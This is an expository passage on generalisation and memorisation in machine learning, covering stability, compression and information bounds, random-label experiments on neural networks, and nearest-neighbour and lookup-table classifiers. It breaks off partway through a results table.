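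For any rule that ignores the order of its examples, the average leave-one-out error over samples of size n equals the rule's average population error when it trains on n − 1 examples, because each classifier is tested on an example that was left out of its training. But the estimate can still be wrong on every individual sample. A parity rule, simplified from an example in Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, shows how this can happen.

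Suppose a fair coin flip decides whether each papaya is tasty. The rule ignores colour and softness, and calls every papaya tasty if the sample contains an odd number of tasty ones and not tasty if the number is even. Its population error is 1/2. If the number is odd, deleting a tasty papaya makes it even, so the rule predicts "not tasty" for the deleted papaya. Deleting a papaya that is not tasty leaves the number odd, so the rule predicts "tasty". Both predictions are wrong, so the leave-one-out error is 1. By the same reasoning, it is 0 when the number is even. The leave-one-out error therefore always differs from the population error by 1/2.

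Hypothesis stability rules this out. For the parity rule it is 1/2, because deleting a tasty papaya reverses every prediction. Bousquet and Elisseeff prove that if a rule has hypothesis stability β₁ and pointwise hypothesis stability β₂, each of these bounds holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

population error ≤ leave-one-out error + √( (1 + 6nβ₁) / (2nδ) )

population error ≤ training error + √( (1 + 12nβ₂) / (2nδ) )

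For the machine with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the margin in the first bound is 0.10, so the newcomer can trust the machine's leave-one-out error. The margin in the second bound is 7.7, so the newcomer learns nothing from the training error. For the nearest-neighbour rule on the unit interval, both margins are about 0.26.

### Stability through a penalty

Uniform stability becomes useful when a classifier returns a score and predicts the label from its sign. A small change in the score then counts as small even if it changes the predicted label. Bousquet and Elisseeff replace the right-or-wrong loss with one that is 1 for a wrong sign and falls steadily to 0 as the score moves further onto the correct side.

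Many learning rules for scores minimise

average loss on the training examples + λ × (size of the classifier)²

For a linear score, the size is the length of the vector of weights. Deleting one of n examples changes only one term of the average, and the penalty keeps the weights from moving far in response. For one such rule, the support vector machine, uniform stability is at most 1/(2λn) if no input vector is longer than 1. With probability at least 1 − δ,

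population error ≤ training loss + 1/(λn) + (1 + 2/λ) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.037 for λ = 1, 0.26 for λ = 0.1 and 2.47 for λ = 0.01. A weaker penalty lets the rule fit the examples more closely but eventually makes the guarantee worthless. Bousquet and Elisseeff conclude that, to be stable in this sense, a rule must depart significantly from ERM and accept some training errors. Foster, Greenberg and colleagues (2019) note that later work significantly improved these bounds.

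### Learnable without uniform convergence

In classification with two labels, every learnable class has uniform convergence, so stability adds no new learnable classes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this no longer holds in a more general setting, where the learner picks any object h to minimise an expected loss.

In their example, the learner looks for the centre of a cloud of points with a great many coordinates. Each training example shows only some of its point's coordinates, chosen by coin flips. The loss of a proposed centre h on an example is the distance from h to the point, counting only the coordinates shown. Suppose every point is at the origin, so the origin is the correct centre and has zero loss.

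A given coordinate is missing from all n examples with probability 1/2ⁿ. If there are more than 2ⁿ coordinates, at least one never appears with probability above 0.63. The point one unit from the origin along a missing coordinate has a training loss of 0. A new example includes that coordinate half the time, so the point's expected loss is 1/2. With infinitely many coordinates, such a point exists at every sample size, so uniform convergence fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then add a small term to the loss that makes ERM select a point with an expected loss of at least 1/2, while the lowest possible is no more than 0.01.

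The problem is still learnable by minimising the training loss plus the penalty (λ/2) × (length of h)². If the loss, including the penalty, changes by at most L when h moves by one unit, then replacing one training example changes the loss of the chosen h on any example by at most 4L²/(λn). If λ shrinks roughly like 1/√n, the expected loss approaches the best possible as n grows. This argument does not rely on uniform convergence, which still fails because the bad points have training losses far below their expected losses.

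Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a problem in this setting is learnable if and only if some learning rule is stable and has a training loss that approaches the lowest possible as n grows. A rule is stable if the effect of replacing one example, averaged over the n examples, shrinks to zero as n grows.

Stability alone is easy to achieve. Any rule becomes stable if it uses only √n of its n examples, because replacing any of the others then has no effect. A memorisation machine with 10,000 examples would store 100 of them. On the unit interval it would get about half of the other 9,900 wrong, for a training error of about 0.495. This is close to its population error of 0.5, although the machine predicts no better than before.

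The theorem also allows successful rules that are not stable. In another of their examples, the learner outputs a finite set of numbers between 0 and 1, and the loss is 1 whenever a number falls in the set. One rule outputs its own training sample, or the empty set if any number occurs twice in the sample. If the numbers come from a continuous distribution, its training loss is 1 and its expected loss is 0. This rule memorises its examples and approaches the best possible loss under every distribution. No rule can behave this way in classification with a learnable class, where every rule's training error approaches its population error.

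### Compression

Floyd and Warmuth describe a rectangle learner that keeps only the top, bottom, leftmost and rightmost positive examples and predicts "tasty" inside the smallest rectangle that contains them. These four examples are enough to rebuild the classifier however many papayas the newcomer has eaten, so the learner can discard the rest.

Littlestone and Warmuth (1986), in *Relating Data Compression and Learnability*, turned this into a general test. A compression scheme of size k consists of two functions. One selects k of the n training examples, and the other builds a classifier from those k alone. The classifier must label all n examples correctly.

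Suppose first that someone fixes in advance which k positions in the sample the scheme will keep. The classifier then depends only on those k examples, and the other n − k serve as held-out data. If its population error is above ε, it gets them all right with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In reality the scheme chooses the positions after seeing the data, so the union bound has to cover all C(n, k) possible choices:

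P[population error > ε] < C(n, k) · (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, this gives:

| Examples kept | Limit on population error |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.027 |
| 10 | 0.056 |
| 100 | 0.30 |
| 250 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 0.75 |

With 100,000 examples, the rectangle learner still keeps four, and its limit falls to 0.0005. The memorisation machine has to keep every example whose label differs from the default, because it cannot recover those exceptions from the other examples. On the unit interval, it keeps about half the sample, so its limit stays near 0.75 however large the sample is.

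In the poor year, when one papaya in ten is tasty, a machine that defaults to "not tasty" keeps only 100 examples out of 1,000. The limit on its error is lower, at 0.30, but this is no evidence of learning because the error rate from chance is 0.10.

Littlestone and Warmuth also allow the scheme to pass on one of M possible messages along with the examples it keeps. This multiplies the right-hand side by M. If the scheme keeps no examples, the result is the bound for choosing, from M classifiers, one that fits the whole sample.

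A scheme's size can be smaller than the VC dimension. Straight lines in the plane have dimension 3, but Littlestone and Warmuth cite a learner that needs only two examples. They proved that a class with a compression scheme of fixed size is learnable, and asked whether every learnable class has one. Moran and Yehudayoff proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (2015) that every one does, with a scheme whose size is exponential in the dimension and does not depend on n. When Ben-David wrote in 2015, it was a long-standing open problem whether a size proportional to the dimension is always enough.

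Ben-David proves that one example is enough for any class of dimension 1, including the non-measurable class on which an ERM rule fails. That rule depends on a single training input, but the compression bound does not cover it because Littlestone and Warmuth also assume measurability.

### Information

A compression scheme counts whole examples. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, count information instead. Let I be the mutual information between the training sample and the classifier, which is how much seeing the classifier reduces one's uncertainty about the sample, on average. The unit here is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. For right-or-wrong scoring, their bound is

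expected generalisation gap ≤ √( I / (2n) )

If the classifier does not depend on the sample, I is 0 and so is the expected gap. If the rule chooses among M classifiers, I is at most ln M nats. For a rule that picks the best of the 2²⁰ coin-flipping guessers, I is therefore at most 13.9 nats, so the expected gap is at most 0.59 with 20 papayas and 0.026 with 10,000.

For the memorisation machine on the unit interval, I is infinite because each input is a real number with endless digits, and the table contains all of them. But infinite mutual information does not single out bad rules. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020) point out in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* that a rule that reveals even one such input has infinite mutual information, although revealing one input does no harm. The most natural rules for learning a cut-off also have infinite mutual information,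 because the cut-off's digits depend on the inputs nearest to it.

Their remedy is to ask an easier question about the sample. Draw 2n examples in n pairs, and flip a coin for each pair to decide which example goes into the training sample. Show an observer all 2n examples and the trained classifier. The conditional mutual information, or CMI, is how much the classifier tells the observer about the coin flips. Each flip is worth one bit, so the CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats, whatever the inputs look like. The bound becomes

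expected generalisation gap ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

A rule that outputs its whole table reveals every coin flip. The limit on its gap is then √(2 ln 2), or about 1.18, at every sample size, which is useless because a gap cannot exceed 1. The machine's classifier reveals slightly less than its table, because storing an input with the default label does not change the classifier's answers. On the unit interval, the observer cannot tell which member of a pair the machine trained on when both are above 0.5, which happens for a quarter of the pairs. The CMI is therefore three quarters of n bits, and the limit is about 1.02, which is also above 1.

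Good rules have a much lower CMI. Steinke and Zakynthinou prove that a rule with a compression scheme of size k has a CMI of at most k ln(2n). A cut-off learner that keeps only the lowest positive example has k = 1, so with 1,000 examples its CMI is at most 7.6 nats and its expected gap is at most 0.12. For rules with zero training error, Steinke and Zakynthinou also prove a sharper limit of 3 · CMI / n on the expected population error, which gives 0.023 for this learner.

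### How much an accurate rule must retain

For some problems, a good rule must retain more than a little information about its examples, although these bounds may suggest otherwise. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) measures the excess information in a classifier, which is the information it contains about the training examples beyond what it contains about the distribution they came from.

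In the simplest problem that Feldman and colleagues study, each input has d numerical features. Negative examples form a bell-shaped cloud around the origin, and positive examples form a similar cloud around an unknown centre. Two positive examples are only slightly similar in any one feature, but the similarity adds up over all d features, so a single positive example is enough to classify new inputs well. They prove that any learning rule that does appreciably better than chance after n examples must retain on the order of d/n bits of excess information.

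With only one training example, a classifier can recognise a new positive example only if it contains some minimum amount of information about it, all of which must come through the training example. The two examples are so weakly related that at most about 1/d of the classifier's information about the training example is also information about the new one. The classifier therefore has to retain on the order of d bits about the training example, nearly all of them irrelevant to the task. With n examples, the minimum falls to about d/n bits, and simple learning rules come close to it as long as n is at most √d.

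The required information falls at different rates for different problems. In another of the paper's problems, all positive examples have the same values for a small hidden set of yes-or-no features, and the required information falls by a factor of about four with each additional example.

Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, reaches a similar conclusion for a more limited observer, who sees only the difference between the losses on the two examples in each pair. In Yueksel's simplest case, the learned weights are the average of the n training inputs. Including an example in that average lowers its loss by about 1/n compared with its partner. With 1,000 examples that is 0.001, which hardly matters for prediction. But if there are at least as many features as examples, the random variation in the difference is at most of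 the same order, so the observer can often tell which of the two was in the training sample. Information measures whether such a trace can be detected, even if it has almost no effect on the error.

Yueksel proves that this is unavoidable for a family of linear problems that includes logistic regression with a penalty. Suppose the number of features is at least proportional to n. For every rule that is accurate across the family with about the fewest examples possible, there is at least one distribution under which its loss differences reveal on the order of n bits. The standard bounds based on this information therefore cannot shrink to zero, although the true gap shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. The amount Yueksel proves is small, about 0.0004 bits per example in the simplest case, so the theorem does not rule out such a bound levelling off at a low value.

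## Training real networks on random labels

A neural network is a classifier whose answers depend on a large number of adjustable weights, often millions. For networks this large, the VC dimension and most measures of stability are hard to determine. Researchers can instead replace the training labels with random ones, train the network as usual and see how many of them it fits. Random labels contain no pattern, so a network that fits them must have memorised them. The test estimates a measure of capacity called Rademacher complexity.

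### Rademacher complexity

Write the two labels as +1 and −1. Take n inputs, ignore their real labels and flip a fair coin for each, with σᵢ = +1 for heads and −1 for tails. For a classifier h, the product σᵢh(xᵢ) is +1 where h matches the coin and −1 where it doesn't. The Rademacher complexity of a model class on these inputs is the best average match that any classifier in the class achieves, averaged over all the ways the coins could fall:

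Rademacher complexity = E[ max over h in the class of (1/n) Σ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A classifier's average match is 1 minus twice its training error on the coin-flip labels, so the definition can also be written

Rademacher complexity = 1 − 2 × (expected lowest training error on coin-flip labels)

A class with only one classifier has a complexity of 0, because that classifier matches half the coins on average. Cut-offs on three inputs can produce four of the eight labellings (000, 001, 011 and 111), and each of the other four differs from one of these in a single label. The lowest training error is therefore 0 half the time and 1/3 the other half. The average is 1/6, which gives a complexity of 2/3.

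The complexity reaches its maximum of 1 only if the class fits every outcome of the coins perfectly, and so shatters the inputs. Straight lines have a complexity of 1 on three papayas that are not in a row. On four papayas in general position, lines produce 14 of the 16 labellings and make at best one mistake on each of the other two, so the complexity falls to 15/16.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote the standard bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier in the class satisfies

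population error ≤ training error + Rademacher complexity + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) )

For lines and 1,000 papayas, the complexity is at most 0.17, and the gap is at most 0.30 with 95% confidence, close to the 0.31 from the ghost-sample argument. For a class that shatters the sample, the bound is above 1, so it puts no useful limit on the gap.

Unlike the VC dimension, this measure depends on the particular inputs. Suppose the newcomer rates 100,000 papayas on the coarse scale of 100 ratings, with about 1,000 papayas at each rating. A lookup table can give each rating only one label, so the best table matches about 51.3% of the coin flips, which gives a complexity of 0.025. If the newcomer measures so finely that all 100,000 ratings differ, the best table matches every coin flip and the complexity is 1.

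### CIFAR-10 and ImageNet with random labels

Nobody can search every setting of a real network's weights for the best match, so researchers use the ordinary training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss on one small batch of examples at a time. One pass through the training set is called an epoch. SGD may miss a fit that exists, so a failure to fit random labels does not show that the complexity is low.

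A perfect fit to even one set of random labels is more informative. Changing one label changes the best average match by at most 2/n, so the result for one set is likely to be close to the average over all sets. With two labels and 50,000 examples, one perfect fit shows with 95% confidence that the complexity is at least 0.989.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, carried out the founding experiment. They trained standard image networks on the true labels and again on labels drawn at random, without changing the size of the network, the optimiser or its settings. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten equally common classes, so chance is an accuracy of 10%. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

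| Network | Weights | True labels, regularised: test | True labels, unregularised: test | Random labels: training | Random labels: test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 89.05 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 81.22 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

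Inception and AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The other two networks connect each unit to every unit in the next layer. Training accuracy on the true labels was at least 99.8% in all eight cases.

Regularisation here means weight decay, which penalises large weights. For the two convolutional networks, it also includes data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped versions of each image. Regularisation improved test accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The networks predicted far better than chance without it, so it cannot be the main reason they generalise.

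The unregularised Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones. On random labels, SGD has trained an ordinary network to be a memorisation machine. A bound that depends only on the model class and the images is the same for both sets of labels, so it must be at least about 90 points even when the labels are true.

ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes and a chance accuracy of 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues used a larger Inception network and a third regulariser, dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training.

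| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 |
| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 |

Regularisation matters more here, since removing all of it lowers test accuracy by 18 points. But even with dropout and weight decay, the network fitted 91% of more than a million random labels. In one case, on CIFAR-10, weight decay did prevent AlexNet from fitting the random labels, although Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them.

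Zhang and colleagues also scrambled the pixels of each CIFAR-10 image in a different random order and, in a separate experiment, replaced the images with random noise. The convolutional network still reached zero training error. On new noise images, no classifier can be right more than 10% of the time, because the images are unrelated to the labels. The network began to fit both the scrambled images and the noise sooner than it began to fit real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do.

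Random labels increased total training time only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling, but then it fell quickly. The researchers had expected training to fail or slow down badly.

A short construction shows why a network of this size can fit any labels at all. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit every labelling of n distinct inputs with d features:

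1. Choose a direction a so that the n inputs have different values of a·x, and number the inputs in increasing order of that value.
2. Give the network n hidden units. Unit j outputs max(a·x − bⱼ, 0), so it is off below the threshold bⱼ. Place b₁ below the first input and each later threshold between two neighbouring inputs.
3. The first input switches on only unit 1, so choose that unit's output weight to give the first input its label. The second input switches on units 1 and 2, so choose the weight of unit 2 to correct the second label, and so on.

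Each new weight fixes one more label and leaves the earlier ones unchanged, because its unit is off for all the earlier inputs. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, fitting every training label takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of the number in the smallest network in the experiment. The experiments also show that SGD can find such a solution, which the construction does not establish.

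### Patterns before noise

Zhang and colleagues also gave random labels to only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 images. The network fitted the training set perfectly at every fraction, and its test error rose steadily towards 90% as the fraction approached 1. A network can therefore learn the pattern in the correctly labelled images while memorising the random labels.

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of the training images in CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and tracked accuracy on held-out images with true labels. The network learned the general pattern first, so held-out accuracy peaked while training accuracy was still low, then fell as the network went on to fit the random labels.

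In a second test, they trained 100 networks for a single epoch from different starting weights and counted how often each of 1,000 examples was misclassified. With real data, many examples were right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. A lookup table would not produce this pattern, because it can store any example as easily as any other. With noise in place of the images, the differences between examples were no larger than chance would produce. Real images with random labels fell in between, so the networks were making some use of patterns the images share even when the labels were random.

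Arpit and colleagues also measured how often an imperceptible change to an image would alter the network's prediction. This happened more often in networks trained on noise, and it became more common during training as the network went from fitting the true labels to fitting the random ones. By this measure, memorising requires a more complex classifier than learning the pattern does.

Dropout considerably slowed the fitting of random labels at settings that hardly affected accuracy on real data. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' conclusion about regularisation. A regulariser can make memorisation slower than learning even if it does not prevent it, and this matters because training usually stops after a limited time.

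### Memorising networks on new images

Chance accuracy does not show whether a network that has memorised random labels has anything like the memorisation machine's default. The network could score at chance by always giving the same answer, by giving the label of the nearest training image, or by guessing arbitrarily.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, compared networks with one another. They trained 20 convolutional networks on the full CIFAR-10 training set in each of three conditions: true labels, random labels, and random pixels in place of the images. Within a condition, all 20 networks had the same images, labels and settings, and differed only in their starting weights.

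Each network gives a probability to each of the ten labels. Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If all 20 networks give the same probabilities, the two terms are equal and the divergence is zero, however confident the networks are. If each network is certain but they choose different labels, the second term is zero and the first is large.

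With true labels, disagreement stayed low on both training and test images. With random labels, the networks diverged for a while during training, then agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On the test images, their confidence and disagreement kept growing, while their accuracy stayed near chance. Across different starting weights, the networks were equally likely to predict any of the ten labels for a given test image.

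The networks disagree on new images, so they can't all be using the same fixed default label, or all copying the label of the nearest training image under the same distance measure. Each network might still copy from neighbours using its own distance measure. Among the lookup tables, the closest match is the one that returns an arbitrary but fixed answer for each new input, with different answers in every copy.

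On random pixels, the networks disagreed on new inputs about as much as 20 equally confident guessers choosing independently would. On real photographs with random labels, they disagreed somewhat less, so they all treated new photographs partly the same way.

In *Neural Network Memorization Dissection*, Gu and Tresp (2019) had reported a similar contrast in a handful of networks. They generated images that one network assigned strongly to a given class and showed them to the other networks. Networks trained on true labels responded similarly, even when their architectures differed, but those trained on random labels did not, even when only their starting weights differed.

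### Presentations per example

Attri and Guth then asked how many times a network has to see an example to memorise it. If a network stored each pair of image and label independently, this number would not depend on how many other pairs were in the training set. They trained on nested subsets of 3,125 to 50,000 images and recorded the first epoch at which training accuracy reached 95%. Since the network sees every example once per epoch, this is also the number of times it has seen each example.

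The number fell as the dataset grew, even with random labels. For n examples, a simple curve fitted the results well:

presentations per example = a + b/n

When the batch size and the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) stayed fixed, a was about 10.3 for true labels, 34.7 for random labels and 29.4 for random pixels. The value of b was nearly the same in all three conditions, between 72,000 and 78,000. With b = 75,000, the curve gives:

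| Training images | True labels | Random labels | Random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,125 | 34 | 59 | 53 |
| 12,500 | 16 | 41 | 35 |
| 50,000 | 12 | 36 | 31 |

A decrease is expected with true labels, because each new picture of a horse helps the network classify other horses. With random labels, each example contains no information about any other example's label, so the fall from 59 to 36 is inconsistent with storing each example independently.

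Multiplying the curve by n gives the total number of presentations, an + b. On this reading, the network needs about 75,000 presentations, or roughly 700 batches, to get started, and then a constant 34.7 presentations for each random label. Each example needs fewer presentations in a larger set because the initial presentations are shared among more examples. After that start, the number of presentations grows in proportion to the number of labels, much as the size of a lookup table does. Attri and Guth do not identify the mechanism, and the fit cannot show that training has two such stages, though Zhang and colleagues did see a slow start followed by rapid fitting.

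Part of a start-up overhead could come from learning the structure of the inputs. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different ones. In some set-ups, it fitted the second set faster than a fresh network did, even when the new labels were also random. The first layer's weights had lined up with the directions in which patches of the images vary most. A table of the first 20,000 images would not have helped with the second set. But learning this structure cannot explain all of Attri and Guth's effect, because b was just as large for random pixels, which lack it.

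There is also little evidence for the curve. It has two adjustable numbers and is fitted to only five dataset sizes, with a single training run for each point. Attri and Guth offer it only as a description. When they raised the batch size and learning rate in step with dataset size, the decrease remained for random labels. For random pixels, it disappeared in the larger subsets, and the three largest were not fully memorised within 100 epochs.

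Other experiments showed the opposite trend. Arpit and colleagues reported that a fully connected network needed more epochs to fit a larger dataset, especially when noise replaced some of the images. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained small transformers, the type of network used in language models, on random labels. The number of epochs rose exponentially with the share of the network's estimated capacity that the labels filled, from about 15 at 2% to about 3,100 at 50%. Competition for space may explain this rise, whereas Attri and Guth's network had millions of weights for 50,000 labels. Arpit and colleagues' network also had millions of weights, so competition is a less likely explanation for their result. The direction seems to depend on the set-up, but independent storage predicts neither trend.

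The networks look more like lookup tables in how much storage they need, which for a table grows as n. Attri and Guth varied the network's width, the number of units in each layer, and found that the width needed for random labels grew roughly as n^0.4. Most of the weights connect one layer to the next, so their number grows with the square of the width, and the number needed grew roughly as n^0.8. For random pixels the exponent was between 1.0 and 1.4.

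### Label recording scores

The same test works on any classifier that can be trained. *The Label Recorder Method* (Rong, Khant and colleagues) defines a method's label recording score as its average training accuracy on data whose labels have no relation to the inputs. With two labels, a method that always found the best fit in its function class would score (1 + Rademacher complexity)/2. Real methods may miss the best fit, so their scores give a lower limit on the complexity.

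They took 300 images of handwritten zeros and ones, shuffled the labels and averaged over 500 trials. They also tried inputs drawn at random.

| Method | Digits, shuffled labels | Random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Decision tree, depth 6 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Decision tree, depth 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
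| Six nearest neighbours | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Nearest neighbour | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Even simple methods memorise a little. The scores are higher on random inputs because these are more spread out than images of two digits, and so easier to separate.

To turn a score into a capacity, Rong and colleagues compare it with that of a lookup table that has room for m of the n examples and guesses the rest. With ℓ equally common labels, the table's expected accuracy is

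1/ℓ + (1 − 1/ℓ) × m/n

Solving for m gives the size of the table with the same score. Logistic regression scored 0.66 on 300 digits, so it is equivalent to a table with room for 96 of them.

The conversion assumes that a method has a fixed storage capacity, but some methods do not. The six-nearest-neighbours rule counts each training example among its own neighbours, so the example's label has one vote out of six. With random labels and ties broken by a coin flip, the rule predicts that label 21 times in 32, or 65.6% of the time. The formula therefore gives a capacity of 31% of the dataset, whatever its size, although the rule stores the whole dataset.

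A high score does not show that a method predicts badly, either, since the nearest-neighbour rule can predict well and scores 1.00, the same as a memorisation machine. The score can show how much a setting restrains a method. For instance, reducing the depth of a decision tree from 16 to 6 lowers its score on the digits from 1.00 to 0.79.

Researchers often express a network's capacity in bits. A random label from ten classes takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, to specify. If a trained network gives the correct label a probability p, specifying it with the network's help takes −log₂ p bits, and the difference counts as information stored in the network. Song and Ye increased the number of random labels until the total stored information stopped rising, and found a capacity of about 0.785 bits per weight. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues used random strings instead of labels in *How much do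 language models memorize?* (2025), and found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight for language models. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised their figure only from 3.51 to 3.83.

The 50,000 random labels for CIFAR-10 amount to about 166,000 bits. At Song and Ye's lower rate, a network the size of the small Inception could store nearly eight times as many. The comparison is rough because the rate comes from a different kind of network.

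All such capacity figures are lower limits, since longer or better training might store more. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) gives an extreme case for adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers add to a finished language model. For several models, the measured capacity was zero on the largest dataset, because no random sequence had passed the threshold for counting as stored when training stopped. The same adapters had a positive measured capacity on smaller datasets.

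### Random-label prediction heads

Training a network on random labels shows what its architecture can memorise, but not how much it memorises when the labels are real. Becker and colleagues address this by giving each training image two labels, its true class and a random one. The network trains on the true classes as usual. An extra layer, the random-label prediction head, is trained to predict the random label from the network's final internal description of each image. Only the head learns from the random labels, so the rest of the network is unaffected.

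On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head was right about 70% of the time by the end of training, compared with 0.001% for guessing. A head attached to an untrained network could not fit the random labels, and heads on early layers did much worse than heads on late ones. Training on true classes had therefore produced descriptions that let a single layer tell most individual images apart.

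The head stores the random labels, which the network never had access to, so the 70% doesn't measure how many labels the network has memorised. Accuracy also depends on the head's size. A small head did well only on small datasets, and adding a hidden layer raised accuracy considerably. A high score alone also doesn't show that the network treats its training images differently from new ones, because its descriptions of new images might be just as easy to tell apart.

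The method is better suited to comparisons that keep the head the same. As Becker and colleagues widened a network, the head's accuracy rose closely in step with the whole network's accuracy when they trained it on random labels. Dropout and weight decay both lowered it.

The head can also be used to reduce memorisation during training. Becker and colleagues added a penalty that made the network change its descriptions whenever the head predicted a random label correctly. This raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One reason is that some CIFAR-100 test images are near-copies of training images, so memorising the training images helps on the test. The penalty did less harm on a version of CIFAR-100 without the copies. On ImageNet, penalising the last layer also made heads on some early layers better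 at predicting the random labels, so part of the memorisation had moved to those layers.

The head's accuracy on an individual image is a poor guide to whether the network depended on having seen that image. In 2020, Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang introduced a more direct score, which compares how often networks classify an image correctly when it is in the training set and when it is not. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between this score and the head's accuracy on each image was only 0.08. Noise in the head's results cannot explain the low correlation, because repeated estimates of those results had a correlation of about 0.9 with each other. An image can be easy to tell apart from all the others even if the network would have classified it correctly without seeing it.

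## Classifiers that fit every example and still predict well

The memorisation machine fits every example and learns nothing. Other classifiers also fit every example but predict well, and some of them use exactly the same stored table. Zero training error therefore does not show whether a classifier has learned.

### The nearest-neighbour rule

The nearest-neighbour rule stores the same table as the memorisation machine but gives a new input the label of the closest stored example instead of a default label.

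On the unit interval, the rule gives the same answers as a cut-off halfway between the nearest stored inputs on either side of the boundary. Its population error with the five earlier examples is therefore 0.075, compared with 0.5 for the machine. With n examples, its expected error is about 1/(2n), which falls towards zero as n grows.

The two rules differ only in how they label inputs they have not stored. The nearest-neighbour rule relies on nearby inputs usually having the same label, which is true everywhere on the interval except close to 0.5. If a separate coin flip had determined each input's label, the neighbour's label would be useless and both rules would have an error of 1/2.

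### Cover and Hart's limit

Now suppose that one label in ten, at random, is the opposite of what the input's position predicts. The machine's error stays at 1/2. The nearest-neighbour rule gets a new example wrong when either the new label or the neighbour's label is atypical, but not both:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

The Bayes error is 0.10, so the rule errs nearly twice as often as the best possible classifier.

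Thomas Cover and Peter Hart worked out the general limit in 1967, and Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018), in *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, restate it. As n grows, the nearest neighbour of an input x gets so close that its label is 1 with probability close to η(x), the same as for x itself. The two labels are independent, so they differ with probability 2η(x)(1 − η(x)). Writing R* for the Bayes error, the rule's error approaches

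E[ 2η(X)(1 − η(X)) ] ≤ 2R*(1 − R*)

The two sides are equal when the noise is the same everywhere, which gives:

| Bayes error | Limit for the nearest-neighbour rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 |

More data does not bring 0.18 down to 0.10. Each mislabelled example determines the prediction throughout the region closer to it than to any other example. As n grows, these regions become smaller but more numerous, and together they always cover about a tenth of the inputs.

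A majority vote among the three nearest neighbours reduces the error to about 12%, just as three stored copies of a rating did for the machine. But at the position of a mislabelled example, its two nearest neighbours usually outvote it, so the training error is no longer zero.

### Networks of small lookup tables

The nearest-neighbour rule needs someone to supply a good measure of distance. In *Learning and Memorization*, Chatterjee (2018) tested how well a classifier can predict by memorisation alone, without such a measure.

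The first task was to separate the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 in MNIST, with each of the 784 pixels reduced to black or white. A single lookup table would need 2⁷⁸⁴ rows. The 60,000 training images would leave nearly all the rows empty, so its outputs for new images would be mostly random.

Chatterjee instead built a network with five layers of 1,024 small tables, followed by one table that gives the final answer. Each table in the first layer takes 8 randomly chosen pixels as input, and each later table takes the outputs of 8 randomly chosen tables in the layer before. Eight black-or-white values can form 256 patterns. For each pattern, a table counts how many training images of each class produce it, then returns the more common class whenever that pattern appears. Chatterjee filled in the tables one layer at a time, always using the true class as the target. Unlike SGD, this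 method does not search for better settings.

The network was right on 89% of the training images and 87% of the 10,000 test images. The average training accuracy of a table rose from 61% in the first layer to 88% in the fifth. Chatterjee then varied the number of inputs to each table and repeated the test with shuffled labels (accuracies in per cent):

| Inputs per table | True labels: training | True labels: test | Shuffled labels: training | Shuffled labels: test |
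|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66 | 66 | 51 | 53 |
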